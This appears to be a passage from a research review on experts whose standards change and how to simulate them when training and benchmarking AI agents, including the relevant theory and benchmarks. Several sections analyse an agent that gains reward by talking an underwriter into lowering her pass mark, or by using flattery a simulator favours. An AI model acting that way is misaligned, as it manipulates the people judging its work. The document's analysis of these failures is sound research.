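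Drift often has only minor consequences for students. Measurement Inc., a scoring company, summarises a study in which drift over three rounds of an exam changed students' final scaled scores by less than one point. Drift is still awkward to correct. If an examiner is always two marks too harsh, the exam board can add two marks to every score that examiner gives. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) explains that this stops working if the examiner's severity changes partway through. A developer who trains a simulator on an expert's past scores has the same problem, because no single correction fits the scores from both before and after the change.

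According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, examiners who have just seen good performances also give lower scores to borderline candidates, and they are largely unaware of doing so. Yeates and colleagues cite experiments that found a moderate "contrast effect" of this kind, about 0.6 standard deviations, but they found none in the Keele exam. They suggest that the detailed instructions for each task may be one reason, though their study didn't test this. If they are right, a real underwriter with a thorough checklist would be less affected by the last memo she read.

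### Feedback that depends on the learner's past performance

An expert can respond differently to the same work without changing her standard. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

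The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares. Others saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and a third group saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The dog's first step in that episode was the same for all three groups, and the table shows the average feedback on that step.

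| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

So workers rewarded the detour if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant. Each worker saw only one kind of dog, so the experiment doesn't show a single trainer becoming harder to please. But it suggests that a trainer would as the learner improves, since workers with a bad dog rewarded the same step that workers with a better dog punished.

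MacGlashan and colleagues compare this kind of feedback to the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected future reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual, and V^π(s) is the expected future reward if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a memo is worth 0.6 to the underwriter. If the agent's memos are usually worth 0.4, her feedback is +0.2. Once they are usually worth 0.8, the same memo gets −0.2, even though her weights and pass mark haven't changed.

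MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns from relative feedback and used it to teach a robot five behaviours. But a developer can't use this feedback to measure progress, because the average stays near zero however good the agent becomes. An environment with this kind of expert therefore also needs an absolute score. It shouldn't treat the expert's less favourable response as a new requirement, or the agent will start looking for a rule that doesn't exist.

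### Why people ask for something new

Of the experiments above, only the one by Shankar and colleagues asked people to explain their judgments as they went. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected such explanations on a much larger scale. Its 1,058 participants each chose two tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with one of 20 language models. They privately noted why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 of these notes.

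In one example, an inexperienced traveller asks for help preparing for a trip, and the assistant replies with a standard checklist. The traveller writes in a note that the checklist is too generic and overlooks the conference they are travelling for, but their next message only asks for a structured breakdown. Anyone reading only the messages might think the traveller had become interested in structure.

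People often leave their dissatisfaction out of their messages. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in people's notes but only 450 in their messages from the same conversations. Three leading language models were also poor at guessing people's reactions, with their guesses averaging 2.54 on a similarity scale from 1 to 5. A developer who wants to learn how experts' standards change therefore needs more than a transcript of their comments.

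Users rarely reversed a request openly. Excluding the first request in each conversation, about 76 per cent of their messages extended the previous task and only about 4 per cent retried or revised it. But an extension can contain a new requirement, such as "now add a source for each figure", and Jin and colleagues sorted the messages by how they related to the task, not by whether the user's standard had changed.

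The share of approving reactions also rose from 67 per cent early in conversations to 79 per cent later, perhaps because the replies improved or because the users began to expect less. The participants were ordinary users with everyday tasks, and having to write down their thoughts may have sharpened their opinions.

Professional projects often keep records of changes too. A software team, for example, may log each requirement with the date someone added, altered or withdrew it. Dividing the number of changes by the number of requirements gives a rate of change. The share of assignments that change is just as useful for designing a simulated expert. If only one assignment in twenty changed at a firm, an environment in which every assignment changes would train an agent for conditions it would rarely meet there.

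In a log like this, an entry such as "customer now wants an export button" could reflect an external change, gradual disclosure or an output-driven change. It may also record the correction of a mistake by the team, in which case the customer's standard never changed. Two logs with the same rate of change can therefore require quite different simulators.

### Telling a changed standard from noise and disagreement

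An expert may give a memo a different score on Friday than on Monday because her standard has changed, but also because people don't repeat themselves exactly. If a colleague does the Friday scoring, the two of them may simply disagree. The score that expert i gives to item j at time t can be written as

y = qⱼ + sᵢ + dᵢ(t) + ε

where qⱼ is the item's quality, sᵢ is how generous the expert generally is, dᵢ(t) is how far her standard has moved since the start, and ε is noise.

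If the same expert grades the same item twice, the item's quality and her general generosity cancel out, so her two scores differ only because of noise and any change in her standard. Averaging the differences over many items reduces the noise, which makes a change in her standard easier to detect. Suppose a single score varies randomly by about 0.1. The difference between two scores then varies by about 0.14, and the average difference over 20 memos varies by about 0.03. If the underwriter regrades 20 old memos and their average score has fallen by 0.1, she has almost certainly become stricter.

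Exam boards do something similar. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes "trend scoring", in which markers score answers from an earlier exam again alongside answers from a later one. The same people must score both times to separate a change in individual markers from a change of staff.

The average score can still stay the same when an expert's priorities change. When the simulated underwriter began to care about sources, draft A's score fell and draft B's rose. With the right mixture of such drafts, these changes would cancel out. The developer should compare scores for well-sourced and poorly sourced memos, or ask for a score on each criterion. The developer should also mix the old memos with new ones and not label them as repeats, because an expert who remembers her earlier score may repeat it to look consistent.

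To measure disagreement, a study needs several experts to grade the same items at about the same time. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had the same written rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to leave out "Nike" if it came from "#Nike", while the other wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. If a developer pooled their grades, the simulated expert's standards would seem to change whenever the data switched from one person to the other.

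Experts can disagree substantially. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) analysed 442 sittings of a clinical exam for doctors who had trained abroad. Differences between examiners accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in detailed scores and 8 per cent of the variation in overall grades. A further 67 per cent of the variation in scores and 76 per cent in grades remained unexplained, which can include drift as well as noise.

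Experts differ not just in strictness but also in how far apart they score weak and strong work. In Homer (2023), *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, differences in strictness made up 34 per cent of the variation in scores once the analysis accounted for overall grades, and differences in how examiners spread their scores across the grades made up another 7 per cent. So two underwriters can agree about an average memo and still disagree about how much better an excellent one is.

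### What a faithful simulator would need to reproduce

Shankar and colleagues saw practitioners revise their criteria within about an hour, and the Keele examiners became stricter within one exam session. But Yeates and colleagues compared only early judgments with late ones, so their result doesn't show whether an examiner shifts gradually or all at once. The sudden change at turn 2, 3 or 4 in the warehouse environment is more like the effect of a new regulation than the changes seen in either study.

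Changes in standards are best documented for examiners, and they are small. The Keele shift of 1.3 marks is about 6 per cent of the 21-mark range. Draft A's score in the warehouse environment falls by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, proportionally more than four times as much. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the examiners became stricter overall while the underwriter changed her priorities. None of these studies measured how much a specialist's weights on separate criteria change, which is the quantity required for the pseudocode.

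To identify what causes a change in standards, an experiment has to vary one thing and keep the rest the same. Levari and colleagues varied how common examples of a category were, and MacGlashan and colleagues varied the learner's past behaviour, but neither group tested specialists in their own field. Yeates and colleagues tested specialists and showed that the examiners had changed rather than the students, but couldn't tell whether tiredness or something else had made the examiners stricter. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study gave their own reasons, which are informative but may be incomplete.

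The least understood question is whether a changed standard changes back. Levari and colleagues found that people widened their idea of blue when blue dots became rarer, and that different people narrowed it when blue dots became more common. Nobody in those experiments went back to the original mixture of dots. To test for a return, a researcher could have a real underwriter grade 20 memos, give her several weeks of nearly faultless memos, and then mix the same 20 into her pile. After some weeks of ordinary memos, she would grade the 20 a third time to show whether her standard had gone back.

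## Theory of learning from a standard that moves

An agent has to judge from its underwriter's comments whether her standard has moved, because it can't ask her to regrade 20 old memos. It often has to hand in a draft before it is sure. Theory can show when the agent should ask instead of guessing, how closely any learner can follow a moving standard, and how much an agent might lose by training with a simulation. It can also show what each choice of standard would reward, but not which of the underwriter's standards ought to count.

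### The hidden standard

The usual model is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the situation. In the warehouse case, the visible part s contains the files, the drafts and the comments so far, and the hidden part θ is the underwriter's standard. The agent's action a is a draft or a question, and the underwriter's reply is an observation. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the visible part becomes s′ and the standard becomes θ′ after the agent takes action a.

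Since the agent can't see θ, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible standard, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the underwriter has either the old weights, which favour brevity, or the new ones, which favour sources, and the agent gives the new ones a probability of 0.3. With the new weights she mentions sources in 80 per cent of her comments, and with the old ones in 10 per cent. If her next comment mentions sources, the probability rises to

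(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

If the expert's comment doesn't mention sources, the probability that she is using the new weights falls to about 0.09. If her standard were fixed, a second such comment would lower it to 0.02, and the agent could soon dismiss the possibility. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that she adopts the new weights before each comment, the probability rises from 0.09 to 0.18 before she comments again. A second comment that doesn't mention sources then lowers it only to 0.05, so the agent has to keep allowing for a change.

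The update also depends on the underwriter's habits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point about assistance games, which model how a robot can help a person.

In such a game, the person knows the objective and the robot has to infer it from what she does. The robot should update its belief based on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If a busy underwriter mentions sources in only 30 per cent of her comments even when she wants them, her silence lowers the probability that she wants them from 0.3 to 0.25, not to 0.09. An agent trained with a simulated underwriter who complains promptly would interpret that silence as approval.

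Assistance games assume that the person already knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. The person learns what she likes by trying options, while the robot sees which options she picks but not how much she enjoys them. This setup is closer to output-driven change. Chan and colleagues found that a person who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot can help more when her choices reveal what she has learned.

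### Asking or guessing

The new weights lower draft A's score from 0.83 to 0.55 and raise draft B's from 0.78 to 0.86, so the agent's best choice between them depends on p, the probability that the underwriter now has the new weights. Suppose the agent can instead ask her which weights apply, get a truthful answer and hand in the better draft, with a penalty of 0.02 for taking up her time.

| Choice | Expected score | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 |
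|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in draft A | 0.83 − 0.28p | 0.816 | 0.746 | 0.634 |
| Hand in draft B | 0.78 + 0.08p | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.836 |
| Ask first | 0.81 + 0.03p | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.831 |

The agent should hand in draft A when p is below about 0.065, ask when p is between that value and 0.6, and hand in draft B when p is above 0.6.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent should ask a question only if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. The value is the expected score after hearing the answer minus the best expected score without it. Here the value peaks at about 0.043, when p is about 0.14 and the two drafts are equally good guesses, so the agent should never ask if the penalty is larger than that.

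Suppose a developer trains the agent in an environment where p is 0.7. The agent learns to deliver B without asking, because that scores 0.005 more per task. If real underwriters change their standards in only 5 per cent of tasks, the agent then loses about 0.03 per task compared with delivering A. An agent that habitually asks would have lost only about 0.005. Lowering the penalty for a question in training from 0.02 to 0.01 would have made asking the best choice there too.

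Over several turns the calculation gets much harder, because each draft also affects what the agent will learn later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) notes that exact planning in a POMDP is intractable and proposes a method that plans only a short way ahead. At each turn, the agent updates its belief about what the user wants, estimates the value of asking and of acting, and chooses whichever has the higher value after subtracting costs.

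*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the value-of-information problem to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and argues that under such theories a question's value depends on when the agent asks it. An early answer saves rewriting, but it can go out of date if the standard changes, which is a reason to wait. If the underwriter has a 10 per cent chance of changing her standard each turn, the standard she gives at turn 1 has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving unchanged until turn 6. And if she won't know what she wants until she has seen a draft, a question asked before then can't get a useful answer, however well timed it is.

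### How closely an agent can follow a moving standard

Suppose the agent can't ask and learns only from scores. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how well any learner can do in this position. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward for that option alone. The average reward μ of each option may change at any time, but the total change has a limit V_T, the *variation budget*:

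Σₜ maxₖ |μₖ,ₜ − μₖ,ₜ₊₁| ≤ V_T

They measure the learner's regret, which is how much less it earns than an oracle that always picks the currently best option. In the worst case, even the best learner has a regret of order

(K V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

When the rewards don't change, good methods achieve a regret of order √T.

For example, an agent writes memos on 1,000 warehouses in the style of draft A or draft B, and the underwriter switches between her two sets of weights ten times. Each switch changes A's score by 0.28 and B's by 0.08. Only the larger change counts towards the budget, so the ten switches use up 2.8. The regret per memo is proportional to the cube root of V_T/T, so for the same number of memos, the underwriter's standard must change an eighth as much for the regret to halve.

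If she keeps switching at this rate for ever, the budget grows in proportion to the number of memos, and the guaranteed regret per memo no longer shrinks towards zero with more experience, because that experience keeps going out of date.

Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. An agent that keeps many old scores gets a more precise average, but some of those scores may reflect a standard that no longer exists. Their method, Rexp3, discards all past scores at regular intervals and starts again. With the numbers above, it would restart about every 56 memos. In simulations with two options and a fixed budget of 3, its regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted power of two-thirds. No people took part, so these results test the mathematics and not a model of experts.

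The worst case in their proof divides the budget into many changes, each too small for the learner to detect before the next one comes. If the number of changes is fixed, other methods achieve regret of order √T, however large the changes are. An occasional new regulation should therefore be easier to follow than a slow drift in an expert's priorities. An examiner who becomes stricter about everything to the same degree is a milder case, because the same draft is still the best one.

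Rexp3 also needs the variation budget in advance to set its restarts, and nobody knows that budget for an underwriter. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) compares two methods for an unknown budget that grows with time. One uses a sliding window of recent observations, and the other, "bandit-over-bandit", uses one learning algorithm to tune another. Bandit-over-bandit had much smaller regret in simulations.

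These limits apply to a learner that sees only scores. An agent that also reads comments can discover a switch from one sentence, but only after submitting work. *PREFER* (2026) tested a system that summarises product reviews on a simulated user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimates of the user's interest lagged because feedback came after each summary. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, presumably because it kept trying material that the user hadn't cared about before.

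### Giving older preferences less weight

A developer may also want to train a model on an expert's old judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. It ordinarily gives a judgement from last year the same weight as one from yesterday, so after the expert's standard changes, the old judgements act like wrong labels.

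Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version called non-stationary DPO, which gives older preferences less weight. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(hᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time of preference i, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. hᵢ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than a reference model does. The function σ turns hᵢ into a probability.

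Suppose an underwriter compares drafts A and B once a week, preferring A for the first 80 weeks and B for the next 20. Ordinary DPO weights all 100 comparisons equally, so the model learns to prefer A. If each comparison's weight is instead multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every week of its age, a comparison made 14 weeks before the latest one counts about half as much. The totals become about 7.1 for A and 12.8 for B, so the model learns her current preference for B.

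For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, B_T is an upper bound on how far the best parameters move over the whole period, and n is the number of preferences. For the same total drift, halving the regret bound takes 16 times as many preferences.

They also tested the method on Llama-2-7b, a small language model, using drift they had constructed. In one test, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted current preferences with an accuracy above 60 per cent, against about 55 for methods that ignore time. In another test, one automatic scorer supplied the older preferences and a different one supplied the newer ones. When the change was strong and recent, the gap in accuracy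 reached 20 per cent. Ordinary DPO did just as well when there was little or no drift. None of these tests involved specialists or real people changing their minds.

The method's main weakness for expert work is that it weights a preference only by its age. If the underwriter has always insisted on a complete claims history but rarely mentions it now, the rule loses weight although it still applies. Under gradual disclosure, every old comment remains valid, so discounting discards good evidence. The method also produces a fixed model for the present standard, so it doesn't teach an agent to notice a change halfway through an episode. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) comes closer to that problem by applying a similar argument within a single dialogue, giving earlier turns less weight when a user's intentions shift.

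### How far a simulation can mislead an agent

The agent that trained with p = 0.7 learned the wrong habit because its simulated underwriter changed her mind too often. A more general result, the simulation lemma, limits the harm any such mismatch can do. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002).

Suppose an episode has H turns and a total reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the simulated and real underwriters' replies to the same conversation differ by at most e in total variation, meaning the probability of any set of replies differs by at most e between the two. Finally, suppose their scores for the same finished episode differ by at most h.

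Imagine the same agent working with both underwriters, with their random choices matched as closely as possible. While the two conversations are identical, the next replies differ with a probability of at most e. Over H turns, the probability that the conversations ever diverge is therefore at most He. If they never diverge, the rewards differ by at most h, and if they do, by at most 1. So for any policy π, with V standing for its expected reward,

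|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ He + h

Training picks the policy that does best in the simulation, π_sim, whereas the developer wants the one that does best with real people, π_real. The loss from having the wrong one splits into three parts:

V_real(π_real) − V_real(π_sim) = [V_real(π_real) − V_sim(π_real)] + [V_sim(π_real) − V_sim(π_sim)] + [V_sim(π_sim) − V_real(π_sim)]

The middle part can't be positive, because π_sim is the best policy in the simulation. Each of the other two parts is at most He + h, so the loss is at most 2(He + h). *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument.

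With five turns, e = 0.03 and h = 0.05, a policy's value can differ by up to 0.20 and the loss can reach 0.40. Even if a simulator gets 97 per cent of replies right, an agent that scores 0.9 with it might score only 0.7 with a real underwriter, below her pass mark of 0.8. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05, the developer would need something like e = 0.003 and h = 0.01.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a bound for simulated users that grows with the square of the number of turns. It differs from the bound above mainly because they allow a reward at every turn, so a longer conversation has more reward to lose, whereas the bound above caps the total reward at 1. If each of five turns carries at most a fifth of the total reward, their formula gives 0.18 for e = 0.03, close to the 0.15 that replies contribute above.

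*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr (2024), who show that the dependence of such bounds on the horizon and the error can't be improved in general. In individual cases, the loss can still be much smaller than the bound. In the ask-or-guess example, draft A's expected score is 0.634 in training and 0.816 in reality, a difference of 0.18. The three-part argument therefore gives an upper bound of 0.36 on the loss, but the agent lost only 0.03.

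The direction of the simulator's error also matters. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* studies agents that must keep some cost below a limit, and finds that a mismatch between the simulator and reality increases the data they need only when the simulator understates that cost. By the same reasoning, a simulated underwriter who is too lenient is more dangerous than one who is too strict, at least if the aim is to avoid passing bad memos.

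The bound fails if the developer measured e on conversations that the trained agent no longer produces. Suppose the simulated underwriter is swayed by flattery and the real one isn't, so that their replies to a flattering note differ by 0.9. If one old conversation turn in a thousand contained such a note, flattery added only 0.0009 to the average error. Training then rewards flattery until the agent uses it in every turn. The error on the new conversations is 0.9, even though the simulator hasn't changed, and the bound He is 4.5, which guarantees nothing about a reward between 0 and 1.

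Wang and colleagues therefore define the simulator's error on the conversations that the policy being tested has with real users. To reduce this error, a developer would have to let the trained agent work with real underwriters, compare their replies with the simulator's, correct the simulator and train again. Even this checks the simulator only for the trained policy. The 2(He + h) guarantee also requires the simulator to be accurate for the policy that would be best with real people, and nobody has seen that policy's conversations.

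### Which standard should count

So far, the right score has been the real expert's score. If her standard changes during the work, she has more than one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which a person's way of judging, θ, can change and the AI system can influence it. They compare eight objectives. Three of them score everything by the person's initial standard, by the standard she holds at each moment, or by her final standard:

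- initial: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)
- current: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)
- final: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H)

Two invented cases show how they differ. In both, the agent hands in six drafts and earns a point for each one that passes.

In the first case, a new regulation gives the underwriter the new weights before draft 3, and her pass mark stays at 0.8. One agent ignores the regulation and hands in draft A six times. Another hands in A twice and then switches to B.

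In the second case, the expert uses the new weights throughout, so A fails and B passes. One agent hands in A for the first four turns while it finds sources, then hands in B for the last two. Another hands in A all six times and uses its first two covering notes to persuade her to lower her pass mark from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Agent | Initial standard | Current standard | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
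| Ignores the regulation | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Adapts to the regulation | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Finds the sources | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Talks the pass mark down | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Under the initial standard, an agent gains nothing by persuading the expert, but it is rewarded for ignoring the regulation. The current standard handles the regulation well but rewards persuasion. The final standard rewards persuasion even more, because the two drafts that failed before the expert gave in also pass under the lower bar. The agent that adapted also loses two points under the final standard, for drafts that were right when it wrote them.

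Carroll and colleagues show that scoring by the initial standard doesn't always prevent bad influence either. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to become a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now miserable. More generally, this kind of scoring can lock in whatever someone happened to want when training began.

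Shortening the agent's planning horizon is only a partial remedy. In another example, an assistant can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Under the current standard, doing so loses 100 points at first and gains 100 at every later step, so it raises the assistant's total score only if the assistant plans at least three steps ahead. But a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because it doesn't count the trust it will lose later.

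A fourth objective does well on both warehouse cases. It scores the agent by the standard the person would have had without the AI system, which Carroll and colleagues call the person's natural evolution. The regulation would have come anyway, so the agent that adapts gets 6 points and the one that ignores it gets 2. The underwriter wouldn't have lowered her pass mark on her own, so persuading her earns nothing. In a simulation, a developer can calculate the standard by running the same schedule of changes with an agent that does nothing. With a real underwriter, nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the AI system.

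This objective fails for output-driven change. The couple who asked their architect for a kitchen door would never have wanted one if they hadn't seen his drawing, so scoring by the natural evolution of their standards would give him no credit for adding it. Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism more generally: the objective doesn't reward an AI system for helping people improve their own standards.

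They also propose an objective called ParetoUD. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. Among those policies, it rules out any that another one beats by some standard and at least matches by all the rest. In the persuasion case, it rules out persuasion, because finding the sources earns 2 points and persuasion none at a pass mark of 0.8, and both earn 6 at 0.5. But it can't choose between ignoring the regulation and adapting to it, because one scores higher under the old weights and the other under the new ones. In some other settings, it accepts only the policy of doing nothing.

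One objection to Carroll and colleagues' approach is that the changing standard could be made part of the situation, with a single reward function that takes it into account. They reply that this either amounts to scoring by the current standard, which has the faults just described, or leaves open how to score a moment that would be scored differently under two standards. The reply is convincing, because the table above already includes the standard in the situation and its columns still differ.

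Another objection is that many apparent changes of standard are changes of belief. If an agent hides a flood from the underwriter and she approves the memo, her standard hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be better to model beliefs separately, but point out that someone must still decide to score by true beliefs rather than the ones she holds. That decision seems easy in a simulated insurance office, where the program records the flood, but it is much harder when nobody knows the truth.

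Son and colleagues place their method within this framework. They treat present preferences as the ones that matter, which Carroll and colleagues call a privileged standard, and they accept that later users will get a model that follows past preferences. Someone must choose which preferences matter before the method can discount anything.

A privileged standard is more attractive for experts than for the people in Carroll and colleagues' examples. An underwriter applies an insurer's rules rather than personal tastes like Bob's, and the insurer can say whether it accepts memos at a pass mark of 0.5. A developer could let a change in the expert's standard affect the score only if it matches the insurer's written rules. That would stop an agent from gaining by persuasion, but it would also reject changes like those Shankar and colleagues observed, when practitioners improved their written criteria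 after seeing unexpected outputs. Someone with authority over the work would have to decide which of those revisions to accept.

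## Benchmark tests of agents whose instructions change midway

Whichever standard a developer scores by, the agent has to notice when it changes, meet the new requirement and keep meeting the old ones. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, measure how well language models do this before being trained for it. The benchmarks below use simulated users, written specifications or changing data, not real specialists whose standards change.

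### Noticing that the request has changed

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks for a bank, an airline and a shop, many of them adapted from τ²-bench, an earlier test with simulated customers. In each task, a language model plays a customer with an ordered list of goals, such as proving their identity, checking transactions and disputing a charge. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks if there is anything else. The agent can't see the list, but the customer often announces the change.

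This is closest to gradual disclosure, because the customer's list exists from the start. In the paper's sample conversation, the customer even asks in the first message to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, so the agent has no change to notice. Rana and colleagues wrote the tasks partly by hand and partly with a language model. They reviewed the tasks but don't mention any review by people who work in these businesses.

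The benchmark measures recovery by counting the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5. This separates noticing a change from acting on it. But the main recovery rate counts the agent as having recovered if it acknowledges the change and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves the new goal. A separate success score combines correct actions, compliance with rules and the information given to the customer.

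The table shows both measures as percentages for the banking tasks and the newly written airline and retail tasks. The figures come from the paper's detailed results, which differ in places from those in its main text.

| Model | Airline: recovered | Airline: success | Retail: recovered | Retail: success | Banking: recovered | Banking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 59.5 | 88.0 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 51.3 |
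| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2 | 69.9 | 91.8 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not measured | 40.7 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 27.9 |

The abstract reports a recovery rate of 48.6 per cent for Gemini on airline tasks, but according to the appendix, the team didn't have enough credits to measure that rate.

On the airline and banking tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more changes than Claude but had a lower success score, so a model that acknowledges a change may still handle it badly. The recovery rate also isn't a good measure of whether a model notices a change. For every recovery rate in the table, recoveries and transfers to a human together make up at least 98.5 per cent of the changes, so nearly all the failures to recover were transfers. A model may transfer a customer because it understood the new request but couldn't fulfil it, as GPT-4o did in the sample conversation when the customer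 asked about limits on wire transfers. All three models are now well out of date.

One common failure is that the agent keeps following the old instruction. In an example from Rana and colleagues, a customer asks to do something else first, and the agent is still listing transactions two turns later.

This failure is harder to avoid when nobody announces the change. In one of the six tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. After question 20, the database gains a column of updated electronics prices, but the old price column remains. An agent that keeps using the old column gets an outdated price and no error message. This change is external, but it affects the data rather than anyone's standard for a good answer.

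Asawa and colleagues found that leading models often stuck to incorrect early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A domain expert wrote the database questions, and two or three experts reviewed each of the six tasks. However, an agent gets zero on a question whether it misses the change or notices it and then writes a faulty query, so the score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

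### Meeting a new requirement without breaking old ones

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by applying the new instruction but breaking a requirement that still holds. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight rounds. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. At first the program only has to search Python files. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java.

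Suppose the agent rewrites the program's search function in the last round. The program can now search Go files but no longer finds anything in Python files, so it passes the new tests but fails one from the first round. An agent working for the underwriter would make the same mistake if it added a source for every figure but dropped the claims history to make room.

The change is external because the specification grows at each round regardless of what the agent has written, and the tests for a round cover only what the agent has been told by then. Orlanski and colleagues, who are software researchers, wrote the problems, and at least one other team member reviewed each one. The agent receives every new requirement in writing, so the scores measure only how well it acts on changes, not whether it notices them.

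The table covers some of the newest of the 15 models. It shows the percentage of the 196 rounds in which each one passed the tests of that round's basic functions, all of that round's new tests, and all tests including those from earlier rounds.

| Model | Basic new tests | All new tests | All new and earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 28.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 23.5 | 10.7 |
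| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.0 | 18.9 | 10.7 |

No model passed every round of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 55 rounds, but in 26 of those it failed at least one earlier test. Not all 26 rounds involve breaking something that used to work, because an agent that misses a requirement in round two may fail the same test in every later round.

The set-up also makes this failure more likely than it would be in a conversation. In each round, the agent gets the new specification and its own earlier code but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it must preserve. An agent that could reread all of the underwriter's comments might do better.

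Orlanski and colleagues suspected that messy code makes later changes harder. They measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, and found that it rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs. When they told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Tidier code didn't help the model keep meeting the old requirements, at least within eight rounds. Perhaps the extra instruction distracted it from getting the program right.

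### Finding out preferences that stay the same

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses travel planning to test agents that must ask for the specification because it isn't given in writing. GPT-4o plays a traveller who starts with a vague request and has a fixed set of preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars or restaurants. The traveller reveals each preference indirectly, either when the agent asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight mentions having a packed schedule.

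The user's preferences exist from the beginning and are disclosed gradually, although Qian and colleagues describe the user's intent as evolving. The team curated the preferences and supervised GPT-4o as it generated the travel options. They don't report involving travel agents.

For each part of the trip, the agent earns 1.0 for the best option, 0.8 for any other that meets every preference and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.33, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.32 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.31. These scores are low, given that an agent picking at random from a list of one best option, three other correct ones and 15 unsuitable ones would average (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 19, or about 0.18.

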